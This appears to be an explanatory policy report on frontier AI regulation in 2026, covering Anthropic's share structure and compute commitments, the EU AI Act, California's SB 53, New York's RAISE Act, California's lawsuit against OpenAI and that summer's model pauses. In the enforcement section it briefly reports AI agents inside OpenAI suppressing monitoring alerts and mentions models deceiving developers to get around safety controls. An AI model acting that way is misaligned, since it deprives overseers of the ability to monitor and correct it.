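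Anthropic's shareholders cannot simply vote to end a delay in training. Zvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Computing bills put more pressure on the company. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7.5 billion every six weeks. A delay would not waste all of this money, because the company can use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research.

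Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The rise suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a disaster, but it does not prove they liked it, because a major index provider was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy the shares.

Zvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that pacing AI development has to happen across the industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its research. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. A careful company therefore has a financial reason to want its competitors under the same rules.

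Developers have so far mostly asked for such rules instead of agreeing on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development, while OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that their statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Without those, a company cannot tell whether a rival is keeping the promise.

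### The laws already in force or on the way

The EU and several American states have turned some of these promises into duties.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on sale have until August 2027 |
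| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection; for large developers, also a published framework and regular risk summaries | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

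Illinois has enacted its own frontier law, SB 315, one of the state laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to override. California also enacted two narrower laws in September 2026, SB 1119 on children's safety on companion chatbots and SB 867 on toys that contain chatbots. Neither addresses competition between frontier developers.

SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer still writes that framework. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* explains that large developers must update their frameworks every year and report major changes within 30 days. A company that dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, could comply by publishing the new version. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and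 another for their real practice, in which case the legal promise may be the weaker one.

The fines are also small compared with the gains from an early release. OpenAI earns about $10 billion a quarter, so a $1 million fine equals roughly 13 minutes of its revenue. The EU's cap is much higher, but it is based on revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, which would cap a fine imposed in 2026 at about $138 million. A 30-day delay to a model that brought in a fifth of its third-quarter revenue could cost the company eight times that amount. The cap will rise above $1 billion in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue.

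Neither the AI Act's general-purpose rules nor SB 53 requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can, however, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could matter more than a fine to a company that fears losing the European market.

These laws at least bind competitors equally within their territory, but they may still burden smaller firms. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute the claim that the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spares them higher compliance costs.

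### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. A request comes before any finding that a company broke the law, but an incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. New York cannot enforce its AI safety law until January 2027.

California has gone furthest, though mostly with older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which depends on SB 53.

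SB 53 fits the Hugging Face breach poorly because nobody was hurt. But a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count as a critical incident even without an injury, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. In October, OpenAI admitted that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, which is closer to that description.

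The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost a company with OpenAI's revenue far more than a few $1 million penalties.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. If the problem is that common, a court order against one company would burden it but not its rivals. That is a reasonable argument for a general rule, but a weak defence of OpenAI's own testing. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other attacks, so the scale of the problem is unknown (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

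Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins on that point, every developer will have a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. A law that specifies what a framework must contain would leave companies less room to do that.

### What the law compelled in the summer of 2026

Of the main decisions to hold back models or training that summer, a legal order is known to lie behind only one.

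| Decision | Reason | Compelled by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Export controls on foreign users | Yes, as far as foreign users were concerned |
| OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June | A request from US officials | No order is known, but Anthropic had just faced one |
| OpenAI paused training in July and August | The Hugging Face breach and its own safety review | No |
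| OpenAI paused more work and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Another incident and poor results in internal tests | No |

Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI as "forced" to delay GPT-5.6 after officials found that the model had capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. In practice, OpenAI may have had little choice.

The only legal order took Anthropic's two models off the market for 18 days while competitors kept selling theirs. In the two-company example, this is like making A wait while B can still release, which gives A a reason to resist the order and B no reason to slow down.
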